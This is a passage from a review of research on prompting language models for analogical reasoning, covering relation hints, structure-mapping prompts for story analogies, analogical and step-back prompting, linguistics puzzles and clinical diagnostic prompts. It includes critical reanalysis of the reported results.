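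Das and Balke also asked the models to explain their choices. The explanations often left out the relations that should have decided the answer. When the main relation was "capital of", for example, models often appealed to geographic closeness or cultural similarity instead of working through the other relations as the hint instructed. Das and Balke don't report how often this happened. A model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its answer, but the low scores also suggest that the models mostly weren't following the procedure.

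### Newer models

Stronger models need less help with ordinary word analogies. Das and Balke found that GPT-4 already scored well above the human average on the SAT questions, and that an example with written reasoning improved the GPT models only marginally.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, compared six more recent models with people on 846 analogies missing their last word. They used four plain wordings and never named the relation. Volunteers then rated how similar the relations in the two pairs were, from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's, with GPT-5-mini ahead by 0.18 and o4-mini by 0.17. The difference came from a minority of poor human answers, and the models had no advantage when the researchers compared only the most common answers.

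Identifying a relation can still be hard when the task takes another form. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (October 2026) tested whether 17 models could identify the relation between two words from their definitions. Only eight did better than random guessing without examples, and the number was the same with five examples. A model that fails at this task would be a poor source of self-generated relation hints.

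A hint might help even a model that can find relations, by showing which one is intended. Liu and colleagues give the example "diary is to person as biography is to". People tended to answer "author", because a person writes a diary, while the models answered "subject", because a diary is about a person. Both answers are reasonable, and raters didn't consistently prefer either reading in analogies of this kind. Adding "written by" to the prompt would make "author" the intended answer.

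## Hints about shared structure in stories

Two word pairs can share a relation with a short label, such as "made of", but analogous stories usually share a pattern of causes, which is harder to name in advance. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own hints about such patterns. *Can Language Models Serve as Analogy Annotators?* (Zhang and Lyu, 2025) turned a psychological theory of analogy into a series of prompts. Both papers used the same 18 sets of stories, which come from research on that theory.

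### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out the theory in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). It distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planets revolve around the sun). When people hear that an atom is like the solar system, they carry over the relation but not the attribute, so they infer that electrons revolve around the nucleus without concluding that the nucleus is yellow.

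People don't carry over every relation, though. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass belongs in the analogy. To explain this, Gentner separates first-order relations, which connect objects, from higher-order relations, which connect other relations. Causation is the main example:

CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

According to her "systematicity principle", people prefer relations that belong to a connected system like this one. Mass is part of the system because it determines which body circles the other, while heat has no effect on the orbits.

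The stories come from Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, who predicted that people would judge a comparison to be sounder when the two sides share more relational structure. In one source story, a teacher named Mrs. Jackson wants a raise. The principal raises his own salary by 20% and says there is no money for the teachers, so she sets fire to his office in revenge. Two other stories are about McGhee, a sailor who wants a few days on land. In the true analogy, the captain announces a vacation for himself and says everyone else must stay on the ship, so McGhee blows up the captain's cabin. In the false analogy, McGhee gets impatient and tries to blow up the cabin before the captain has announced anything. The two sailor stories contain almost the same events, but unfair treatment causes the attack only in the true analogy.

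In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) asked 54 undergraduates and GPT-3 to pick the more analogous story in problems like this. The students clearly did better. When the stories had different characters and settings from the source, GPT-3's score wasn't significantly above chance, though GPT-4 did better in a first test.

### Hints that a model writes for itself

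In Inani and colleagues' plain prompt, the model sees the source story and both candidates and must say which candidate is more analogous, replying only "Story A" or "Story B". In the hinted version, the model first reads the three stories and writes a prompt containing "human-like self-generated hints". The instruction to write this prompt doesn't mention causes or structure. The model then gets the stories again with the hints and answers in the same format. Each model answered each of the 18 problems 100 times per prompt.

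| Model | Plain prompt (%) | With hints (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 88.5 | +6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1 | 74.1 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 74.7 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4 | 91.5 | +6.1 |

The students in Webb and colleagues' study scored 84.7%. GPT-4o scored higher than the students only with the hints, while the larger Llama model scored slightly higher than them without hints.

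Each score is based on 1,800 answers, but these come from 18 problems asked 100 times each, and repeating a problem reveals little about how a model would do on other stories. Each problem is worth 5.6 points, so the gains are equivalent to turning between 0.7 and 1.7 problems from always wrong to always right. All four models improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they were all tested on the same 18 problems.

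The hint for the teacher story also leaves little for the second step to do. It explains that McGhee in Story A takes revenge for an injustice, as Mrs. Jackson does, and that in Story B he seems merely impatient and the events are out of order. This is a complete argument for Story A, without the answer itself. The procedure is therefore close to that of Kojima and colleagues, who had a model write a chain of thought and then fed it back to get the answer. Since the plain prompt allowed no reasoning, the gain may come from writing any comparison of the stories, whether or not the model treats it as a hint. Inani and colleagues didn't test "Let's think step by step", which would have been the obvious control.

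The order of the stories is another problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-4 solved 16 of the 18 problems when the right story came first but only 11 when it came second. Putting the right story first would raise GPT-4's score 14 points above its average for the two orders, which is more than any gain in the table. Inani and colleagues knew about this and put the true analogy first in half of the plain prompts. But their template for writing hints has the true analogy as Story A, and they don't say whether they varied this. If they didn't, a model biased towards the first story would tend to write hints that favor the right one. GPT-4o may be less biased than GPT-4 was, so the effect could be small.

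A right answer doesn't require much understanding of causes, either. Inani and colleagues also used BERT, an older model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, and picked the candidate whose numbers were closer to the source's. This method was right on 78% of the problems, more than either of the smaller models with hints. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that this is because the right story often resembles the source sentence by sentence. When they paraphrased the right stories to reduce this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%.

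### Higher accuracy without closer agreement

Inani and colleagues hoped that hints would make the models more like people, so they also checked whether the same problems were difficult for both. For each model and prompt, they correlated the model's accuracy on the 18 problems with the students' accuracy. Hints lowered this correlation for three of the four models. On their conference poster, Inani and colleagues call this the "Accuracy-Alignment Paradox".

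Hints can raise a model's accuracy while lowering its correlation with people's performance, because the correlation depends on which problems the model gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose a model fails some problems that people find hard and some that people find easy. If hints correct only its mistakes on the hard ones, its accuracy goes up, but its remaining mistakes are all on problems that people find easy. The models did much worse than people on four of the problems. In one of these, a squirrel refuses to feed a mockingbird because she dislikes his singing. In both candidate stories, a man's mother refuses him a loan after he gives her a present, but only the true analogy has her refuse because the present is junk.

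Inani and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. As a model approaches a perfect score, its scores on individual problems vary less, which leaves little to correlate. That could apply to GPT-4o, but the two smaller models reached only 74% and 75% with hints, and their correlations fell too. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest accuracy, yet it was the only model whose correlation didn't fall.

The drops may also be noise. Only one of the eight correlations differed significantly from zero, the 0.53 for GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt. With 18 problems, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.08 to 0.80. So there is no sign that hints made the models more like people, but the data don't establish that hints had the opposite effect.

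### Turning the theory into stages

Zhang and Lyu set a harder task. The model sees the source story and one other story, and must put the pair into one of six categories. Besides true and false analogies, these include "literal similarity", where the characters and objects match as well as the causes, and "anomaly", where nothing matches. Each of the 18 sources is paired with five other stories, and none of the resulting 90 pairs is an anomaly.

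Their method, A3E (short for Automated Analogy Annotation Expert), has four stages:

1. **Entity analysis.** The model judges whether the two stories have similar settings, roles and plots, and lists any words they share.
2. **Sentence mapping.** It pairs each sentence with its counterpart in the other story, or marks it as having none.
3. **Relational alignment.** It compares cause and effect in each pair of sentences and labels the pair similar, dissimilar or irrelevant.
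4. **Conclusion.** Fixed rules turn these judgments into a category. A single dissimilar pair, for instance, is enough to rule out a true analogy.

Each of the first three prompts contains a worked example comparing the tortoise and the hare with a fast-running thief who gets caught. A3E therefore supplies both a process hint and a demonstration, and the researchers' rules, not the model, determine the final choice. The baselines were a plain prompt, a request for steps, and one or three demonstrations with chains of thought. The table gives accuracy in percent and omits the one-demonstration baseline.

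| Model | Plain | Step by step | Three demonstrations | A3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 23 | 28 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 24 | 43 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 39 | 43 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 41 | 41 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 31 | 28 | 48 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41 | 39 | 50 | 66 |

Three university students who did the same task scored 63%.

Zhang and Lyu report an average gain of 73%. This must be a relative figure, because the relative gains in accuracy average about 72% over all six models and four baselines. The absolute gains average 23 percentage points. Against the best baseline for each model, which is a fairer comparison, A3E gained 18 points on average, a relative gain of 43%. With 90 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement is real for most of the models, but the 8-point gain for Qwen2.5 14B could be chance.

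Asking for steps changed accuracy by at most 3 points, and slightly lowered it for four of the six models. Three of these models were also tested in Inani and colleagues' experiment, so this is some evidence that their gains there needed more than a general request to reason. The evidence isn't strong, because choosing between two stories is a different task from sorting pairs into six categories.

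Choosing the category seems to have been a large part of the difficulty. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 70B called 84 of the 90 pairs true analogies. It got all 18 true analogies right and none of the false ones. With A3E, it got 13 of the true analogies and 11 of the false ones right. The staged prompt therefore made the model worse at recognising true analogies but much better at telling them from other pairs. Clear definitions of the categories might have produced some of this improvement on their own. Zhang and Lyu print the prompts for A3E but not for the baselines, so it's hard to know how well the baseline prompts defined the labels.

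To test which stages matter, they replaced each in turn with a zero-shot version, using Qwen2.5 72B. Without relational alignment, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, about the same as with three ordinary demonstrations. Without entity analysis it fell to 60%, and without sentence mapping it didn't change. This is roughly what structure-mapping theory would predict, since relational alignment, the stage that compares causes, mattered most. However, the fixed rules use that stage's output to judge both kinds of relation, so poor output would lower accuracy even if the theory were wrong.

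Zhang and Lyu still count sentence mapping as useful, because the average F1 score (which combines how many members of a category the model finds with how often it is right when it uses the label) fell from 0.65 to 0.54 without it. That drop is probably an artifact of how the average is calculated. If the model labels even one pair an anomaly, the average may include a sixth category with a score of zero, which would lower it from 0.65 to 0.54 (0.65 × 5/6).

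Zhang and Lyu don't include a control prompt with the same number of stages and worked examples but without the theory. It would also help to test A3E on new stories, because its rules contain some rather specific choices, such as counting an irrelevant pair as half a dissimilar one when judging first-order relations, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of stories for developing them.

### Failing to find the structure or failing to use it

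Naming the relation between two situations should help a model that doesn't find it. A procedure for matching up the parts may help more if the model finds the relation but doesn't apply it. Lee and colleagues, whose repairs of failed word analogies were described in the previous section, found signs of both problems. When an analogy failed, the models' internal representations still contained facts about the individual words, but the relation between the words was much harder to recover.

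Lee and colleagues also studied stories, using 360 questions from the collection in *StoryAnalogy* (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). ChatGPT got only about 30% of the multiple-choice questions in that collection right, while people got over 85%. Lee and colleagues reduced each question to two options, an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Llama 2 13B scored 42%, Qwen2.5 14B 55% and Gemma 2 9B 61%.

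To test whether Qwen represented the analogies internally, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell analogous stories from distractors. In layers 20 to 30, the classifier was right 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it could have succeeded by detecting shared words, because the distractors share nouns with the source story and the analogous stories mostly don't. The result therefore doesn't establish that Qwen often encodes which story is analogous but fails to use that information.

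Their other measure, an alignment score, is more informative. For each token in the source story, they found the token in the other story with the most similar internal representation, and counted the two as a match only if each was the other's closest. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of tokens in the shorter story. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs", pairs that are similar in role rather than appearance.

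When Qwen answered correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When it answered incorrectly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers, though the middle ones still slightly favored the analogous story. Shared nouns can't easily explain the alignment in the correct cases, because they would favor the distractor. The pattern suggests that many failures begin with matching the wrong parts, as one would expect from structure-mapping theory. But this is a correlation. Lee and colleagues changed the models' representations in the word analogies but not in the stories, so they didn't show that better alignment would have corrected the answers.

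Other research points to the same weakness. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models do well when the analogous story also looks similar but struggle when it doesn't. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) cites earlier work that found models have difficulty grasping the general meaning of a story's parts and carrying causal relations into a new setting. A3E's relational alignment stage seems well suited to the difficulty with causal relations. Measuring the alignment score with and without that stage would show whether it changes how a model matches two stories or only the final label.

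## Asking the model to recall a similar problem or a principle

In the story experiments, the prompt contained both sides of the analogy and the model only had to compare them. People facing a new problem often have to recall, on their own, a similar problem they have solved or a general principle that covers it. Two prompting methods from 2023 use instructions that describe these strategies but leave the model to come up with the problem or principle. The instruction is a process hint, and whatever the model recalls is a self-generated hint.

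### Recalling solved problems

*Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced analogical prompting. The prompt states the problem, then tells the model to recall three to five relevant problems that differ from one another, explain the solution to each, and solve the original problem. The model does all this in a single response. For programming tasks, the prompt also asks for a short tutorial on the core concepts before the recalled problems.

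In one test problem, an airline randomly hands out three steak meals and three fish meals to a crew of six, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5-Turbo first wrote three problems about drawing balls or marbles from a bag. In one, the bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, so the probability of drawing two red balls is 5/8 × 4/7 = 5/14. The model then treated the meals like the balls and correctly answered 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

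The table gives the 2023 scores in percent. MATH contains high-school competition problems, and the BIG-Bench figures are averages over five tasks, including sorting words and working out the order of objects. The Codeforces rows give the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Test and model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Demonstrations with chains | Recalled problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
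| GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.0 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-003 | 14.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| GSM8K, PaLM 2 | 60.8 | 78.2 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 33.0 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| MATH, PaLM 2 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| BIG-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 48.2 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.2 |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

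Analogical prompting beat the request for steps in every row, and it needed no human-written solutions. Its lead over demonstrations was smaller, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo and PaLM 2 on GSM8K it was about one point, roughly the size of the standard error. The largest gain was for text-davinci-003, but this model also got a demonstration of how to recall problems, so the gain may not be due to the instruction alone.

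Adding the tutorial raised the Codeforces scores to 15% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 19% for GPT-4. Without it, the models tended to recall problems that merely sounded similar. For a question about splitting a sequence so that both parts have the same product, they recalled problems about palindromes. With the tutorial, GPT-3.5-Turbo first identified the method of keeping a running product, then recalled problems that use it.

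A model can only recall what it has learned. The older text-davinci-001 solved 9% of GSM8K when it recalled similar problems itself and 11% when a program retrieved similar solved problems from the training set. The newer text-davinci-003 did better with recalled problems, solving 61% compared with 57% for retrieved ones.

### Relevant or random examples

Analogical prompting makes a model write several worked solutions before it answers, which is much more text than an ordinary chain of thought. The gain might come from that extra text even if the recalled problems were irrelevant to the question. *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing what kind of examples the prompt asked for. One version asked for problems "N/A" (not applicable) to the question, and others asked for random problems of the same type, of different types, or from biology. For a question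 about number bases, the model's examples ranged from another number-base problem to how to bake chocolate chip cookies.

These are GPT-3.5-Turbo's percentage scores on the five BIG-Bench tasks that Yasunaga and colleagues used and on three samples of 500 questions from each math test.

| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "N/A" | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
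| Random, same type | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random, biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples did worst on both math tests, where GPT-3.5-Turbo did better after first explaining something unrelated, such as photosynthesis. Relevant examples came last in all three GSM8K samples, and also with a reworded prompt and with two Llama models. They did best on the BIG-Bench tasks, though only by 1.3 points on average, so the benefit of relevance depends on the task.

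The relevant examples may have lowered accuracy while the irrelevant ones had no effect. Qin and colleagues didn't test a prompt without examples, but Yasunaga and colleagues had measured 75.0% on GSM8K with the plain prompt, about the same as the scores with irrelevant examples. The comparison is rough because OpenAI kept updating the model. With relevant examples, the model had scored 77.8% in the earlier paper, 6 points more than in the later one.

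Recalling a similar problem can do harm because a problem that resembles a hard question tends to be hard too, so the model may get it wrong. Qin and colleagues checked examples that the model had written for MATH, 50 of each kind. The model had correctly solved 62% of the relevant ones, 72% of the "N/A" ones and 86% of the random math problems.

To test whether correctness made the difference, they used the examples from the model's responses as demonstrations in a new prompt and changed the answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

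| Answers in the demonstrations | Relevant | "N/A" | Random math |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 37.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's | 44.4 | 41.2 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 36.0 | 38.0 | 37.8 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the examples matters rather than their relevance. But on MATH, the relevant examples went from worst to best with GPT-4's answers, gaining 7.4 points, while the others gained 1.4 or less. This suggests that relevance helps on MATH once the solutions are right. GPT-4's solutions to similar problems may also have shown GPT-3.5-Turbo methods it didn't know. On GSM8K, all three kinds of example scored about 75% with GPT-4's answers, so relevance made no difference.

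Replacing every answer with a random number (bottom row) lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on MATH and at most 3.6 on GSM8K. Similarly, human-written demonstrations keep most of their benefit when their reasoning is invalid. Somewhat more wrong answers in the relevant examples therefore can't easily explain why they did 3 or 4 points worse than others.

Yasunaga and colleagues also checked some of the recalled problems by hand. These problems were relevant and correct for 35 of 50 questions that the model got right, and for 28 of 50 that it got wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. In 8 of those 28 failures, the model relied too heavily on one recalled problem, and in 12 the new problem differed too much from the recalled ones, for instance because it was harder.

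Generating new examples for every question may not be worth the extra computation. Qin and colleagues had the model write a few random math problems once, checked the solutions, and used them as demonstrations throughout the tests. The model then scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 36.8% on MATH, higher on both than with recalled problems. With a fixed set of checked biology questions, it scored 77.9% and 34.9%.

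### Writing an example or reading one

In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) judge self-generated examples more favorably. In their integrated prompt, the model makes up a related problem, answers it, and then answers the test question. In the decoupled prompt, the model gets such a problem already solved, as an example. GPT-4.1 scored 48.8% on GSM8K with the plain prompt, 57.9% with the integrated prompt and 49.1% with the decoupled one. The integrated prompt also scored highest for the other four models on GSM8K and for all five on MATH. They conclude that models benefit from creating the example rather than from having it in the prompt.

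Position may explain much of the difference. With the integrated prompt, the model has already read the test question when it writes the example, so its internal representation of the example can reflect what is relevant to the question. When a demonstration comes before the question, the model processes it without having seen the question. In one control, copying out the ready-made example before answering raised GPT-4o's score on MATH from 32.6% to 35.9%. The integrated prompt raised it to 37.9%, so copying achieved more than half of that gain without the model creating an example.

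These experiments also told the models to answer without a chain of thought. When Gwak and colleagues allowed written steps, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on MATH rose from 34.4% to 78.2% without any examples. Having the model make up a problem first added only 0.8 points more, and 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini. An ordinary chain of thought apparently provides most of the integrated prompt's benefit.

### Puzzles in unfamiliar languages

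A recalled problem should be most useful when it contains information that the question lacks. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, looked for such a case in linguistics puzzles, where the solver has to work out a language's rules from a few translations. One puzzle gives nine sentences in Rapa Nui, the language of Easter Island, including these:

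- "We see you" is "tike'a tātou koe".
- "We bite the bone" is "ŋau tātou ivi".
- "We hit the bird" is "pu'a tātou manu".

The task is to translate "The bird bites you". The verb comes first, then the subject and the object, so the answer is "ŋau manu koe".

In the first stage of Ramji and Ramji's method, a model identifies the family of the puzzle's language, picks related languages it knows better, and writes translation puzzles in them. In the second stage, a model solves the original puzzle using both the given translations and the new ones. The two stages can use different models, including Aya 35B, a smaller model trained on many languages. The table shows the percentage of exact matches. Its first row is the best score from several prompts without extra puzzles.

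| Model that wrote the extra puzzles | Solved by GPT-4o | Solved by Llama 3.1 405B | Solved by Aya 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.19 | 65.81 | 23.53 |
| GPT-4o | 66.91 | 71.69 | 21.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.28 | 67.65 | 20.22 |
| Aya 35B | 65.44 | 71.32 | 15.44 |

GPT-4o gained 7.7 points with its own puzzles, while Llama gained 1.8 with its own and 5.9 with GPT-4o's. The percentages imply a test of 272 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. Aya did worse with every set of extra puzzles, but the puzzles it wrote helped the two larger models. Writing useful examples and applying them therefore seem to be separate abilities.

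GPT-4o made even larger gains on LINGOLY, a collection of puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. On the hardest translation puzzles, its score rose from 12% to 41%. However, the 12% comes from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in the basic prompt or the scoring may explain part of the rise.

It isn't clear what information the extra puzzles supplied. Nobody checked whether the translations were correct, since few people know these languages. Bangime, spoken in Mali, has no known relatives, so the models sometimes wrote puzzles in a made-up one, such as "Xangime". GPT-4o's accuracy on the Bangime questions still rose from 27.8% to 50%, though this may mean only a rise from 5 to 9 correct answers out of 18. Invented words can't teach a model real vocabulary, but they could illustrate a plausible word order or make the model analyze the given sentences more closely. Puzzles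 from an unrelated language family would have been a good control, like the random examples in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

Ramji and Ramji compared self-generated hints with supplied ones. In one version, the prompt named the correct language family, which is a kind of relation hint. The models did better when they had to infer the family themselves. According to Ramji and Ramji, the supplied label often led a model to list many languages in the family and write puzzles in all of them, which added noise.

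Early reasoning models didn't make such help obsolete. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 did well mainly on languages with plenty of written material. On one hard translation puzzle, people scored 89% and o1 48%. The best models have since caught up. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of the Olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a gold-medal score. The paper also found that the leading models' prior knowledge of the languages didn't significantly help them, which leaves less for examples from related languages to add.

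### Recalling a principle

Step-back prompting asks for a general principle or a broader question instead of similar cases. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Take a Step Back*, illustrate it with a physics question: what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold? A first prompt asks only for the principles involved. The model recalls the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, in which P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature. A second prompt gives the model this law along with the question and asks for a step-by-step solution. The old pressure is nRT/V, so the new one is

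nR(2T) / (8V) = ¼ · nRT/V

and the pressure falls to a quarter. With an ordinary chain of thought, PaLM 2 made a mistake on the way and got the question wrong.

Both prompts include a solved example, so the fairest comparison is with a chain-of-thought prompt that also has one. The table gives percent accuracy on high-school questions from MMLU.

| Model and subject | Plain prompt | Step by step | One example with a chain | Step-back |
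|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, physics | 66.4 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| PaLM 2, chemistry | 70.9 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, physics | 51.9 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, chemistry | 55.7 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 |

Step-back prompting beat the better of the two chain-of-thought prompts by 8.2 points in physics and 5.2 in chemistry for PaLM 2, but by only 1.6 and 0.3 for GPT-4. Llama 2 gained 5.2 points in physics and lost 1.4 in chemistry. The tests had only 151 physics and 203 chemistry questions, so the smaller differences mean little. On GSM8K, PaLM 2 scored 84.3% with step-back prompting and 84.4% with "Let's think step by step." Zheng and colleagues suggest that principles such as addition are too simple to need recalling.

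Their largest reported gain, 27 points, was on TimeQA, which asks about facts at particular times, such as which school the scientist Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. The step-back question asks about her education history in general. But this experiment also used the step-back question to search for relevant passages. PaLM 2 scored 41.5% without search, 57.4% with an ordinary search and 68.7% when it used both questions. The step-back question therefore added about 11 points to an ordinary search, probably because the broader question led to better passages.

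In the error analysis for physics, step-back prompting corrected 20.5% of PaLM 2's answers (31 of 151 questions) and spoiled 11.9% (18 questions). This difference falls just short of statistical significance. Fewer than 10% of the remaining errors came from a wrong or incomplete principle. In the rest, the model had the principle but failed later, mostly in its reasoning or arithmetic. More demonstrations of how to find principles didn't help. As with the word analogies, the model found the general idea more easily than it applied it.

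### Tests on newer models

The few tests on models released since then show small gains or none. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) tried step-back prompting for personalised recommendations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best result in the comparison when prompted this way, but it was only slightly better than the baseline. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, didn't improve. In *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025), analogical prompting generally beat chain-of-thought prompting on questions about colored objects and on FOLIO, a formal logic test, but did worse on a third test.

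The largest comparison, *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. For eight models that weren't asked to reason, average accuracy was 48.3% with a direct prompt, 52.7% with a request for steps and 53.0% with analogical prompting. The last two are statistically indistinguishable, so recalling similar problems gave no measurable improvement over writing steps.

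The experiment may underrate analogical prompting somewhat, because its template kept wording meant for math problems even on medical questions. Scoring matters even more, because the recalled problems contain answers in the same format as the final one. A program that read the first answer instead of the last would have changed the method's score by more than 30 points. Preet and colleagues also tested four models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families with reasoning switched on. The models scored 70.8% with the direct prompt and 70.5% with analogical prompting.

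## Procedures borrowed from doctors, lawyers and perspective-taking

The instructions in the previous section, to recall a similar problem or a principle, suit almost any subject. Researchers have also turned more specific procedures into prompts. Some are taught in medical and law schools, and psychologists have proposed another that people may use to work out what somebody else believes.

### Four ways to reach a diagnosis

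Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, tested four procedures that doctors use. They took the diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and removed the answer options so that the model had to name the disease. All the prompts, including the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison, contained the same two solved cases. They differed only in the instruction and the written reasoning.

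In one of these cases, an 80-year-old woman suddenly becomes short of breath after hip surgery. She is drowsy and disoriented, and has pinpoint spots of bleeding on her chest. The diagnosis is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels. Each procedure reaches it differently:

- The differential diagnosis lists six possible causes, including a heart attack and blood loss, and favors fat embolism because of the spots.
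- Intuitive reasoning matches the combination of findings directly to the disease.
- Analytic reasoning explains the mechanism, from the disturbed bone marrow to the blocked vessels in the brain and lungs.
- Bayesian reasoning starts with a probability of 0.05% for fat embolism and raises it to 5%, 10% and finally 60% as it takes in the spots, the confusion and the surgery.

Two physicians graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The test had 518 questions for GPT-3.5 and 498 for GPT-4. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the ordinary chain of thought.

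| Reasoning in the prompt | GPT-3.5 (%) | Change | p | GPT-4 (%) | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46 | | | 76 | | |
| Intuitive | 48 | +1.7 | 0.4 | 77 | +0.8 | 0.73 |
| Analytic | 40 | −6.0 | 0.001 | 78 | +1.6 | 0.35 |
| Differential diagnosis | 38 | −8.9 | <0.001 | 78 | +2.2 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian | 42 | −4.4 | 0.02 | 72 | −3.4 | 0.07 |

The p values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with the other. Savage and colleagues made four comparisons per model, so they required a p value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. By that standard, two of the procedures made GPT-3.5 worse, and none made either model better. The interval for GPT-4's best result, with the differential diagnosis, includes a gain of almost 7 points. But on about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of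 Medicine*, the same procedure scored 34%, compared with 38% for the ordinary chain of thought (p = 0.09).

GPT-3.5 scored only 31% without steps or solved cases, so chain-of-thought prompting did help it, but telling it which steps to take didn't help further. While developing the prompts on 95 other questions, the team had noticed that GPT-3.5 did better when a prompt encouraged steps without specifying them.

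The Bayesian prompt may not be a fair test of its procedure. By Bayes' rule, a finding F multiplies the odds of a disease D by

P(F | D) / P(F | not D)

Going from 0.05% to 5% therefore implies that the spots are about 105 times as common with fat embolism as without it. The demonstration doesn't give this ratio or any reason for it. The last step of the other solved case gives a probability of 55% for a heart attack and then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome, an inflammation that can follow a heart attack. Both cases follow the form of Bayesian reasoning without showing how to calculate the probabilities.

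Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-4 didn't improve. It may work too differently from a doctor to benefit, it may write the requested reasoning to fit an answer it has already reached, or it may have been as accurate as the case descriptions allow. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the journal cases, where GPT-4 got more than 60% wrong and asking for a differential diagnosis didn't help.

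Tests on newer models have produced mixed results, and few isolate the effect of the procedure. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* compared prompts on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini in 2025. Prompts that emphasised safety or asked the model to reflect on its own thinking scored highest for diagnostic accuracy, by an average of 8.4 points. Reflective prompts also averaged 76.8% for the quality of ethical reasoning, compared with 68.1% for zero-shot prompts, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of reflection from that of the extra steps it produces. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* also reports a gain, on radiology quiz cases. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, also from 2025, calls the choice of prompt a "core determinant" of accuracy but found no overall difference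 in accuracy between methods. Reasoning models may gain the least. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, explicitly asking for reasoning significantly improved how well general models detected surgical complications, while the gains for reasoning models were small and not significant.

### Whether a familiar format is easier to check

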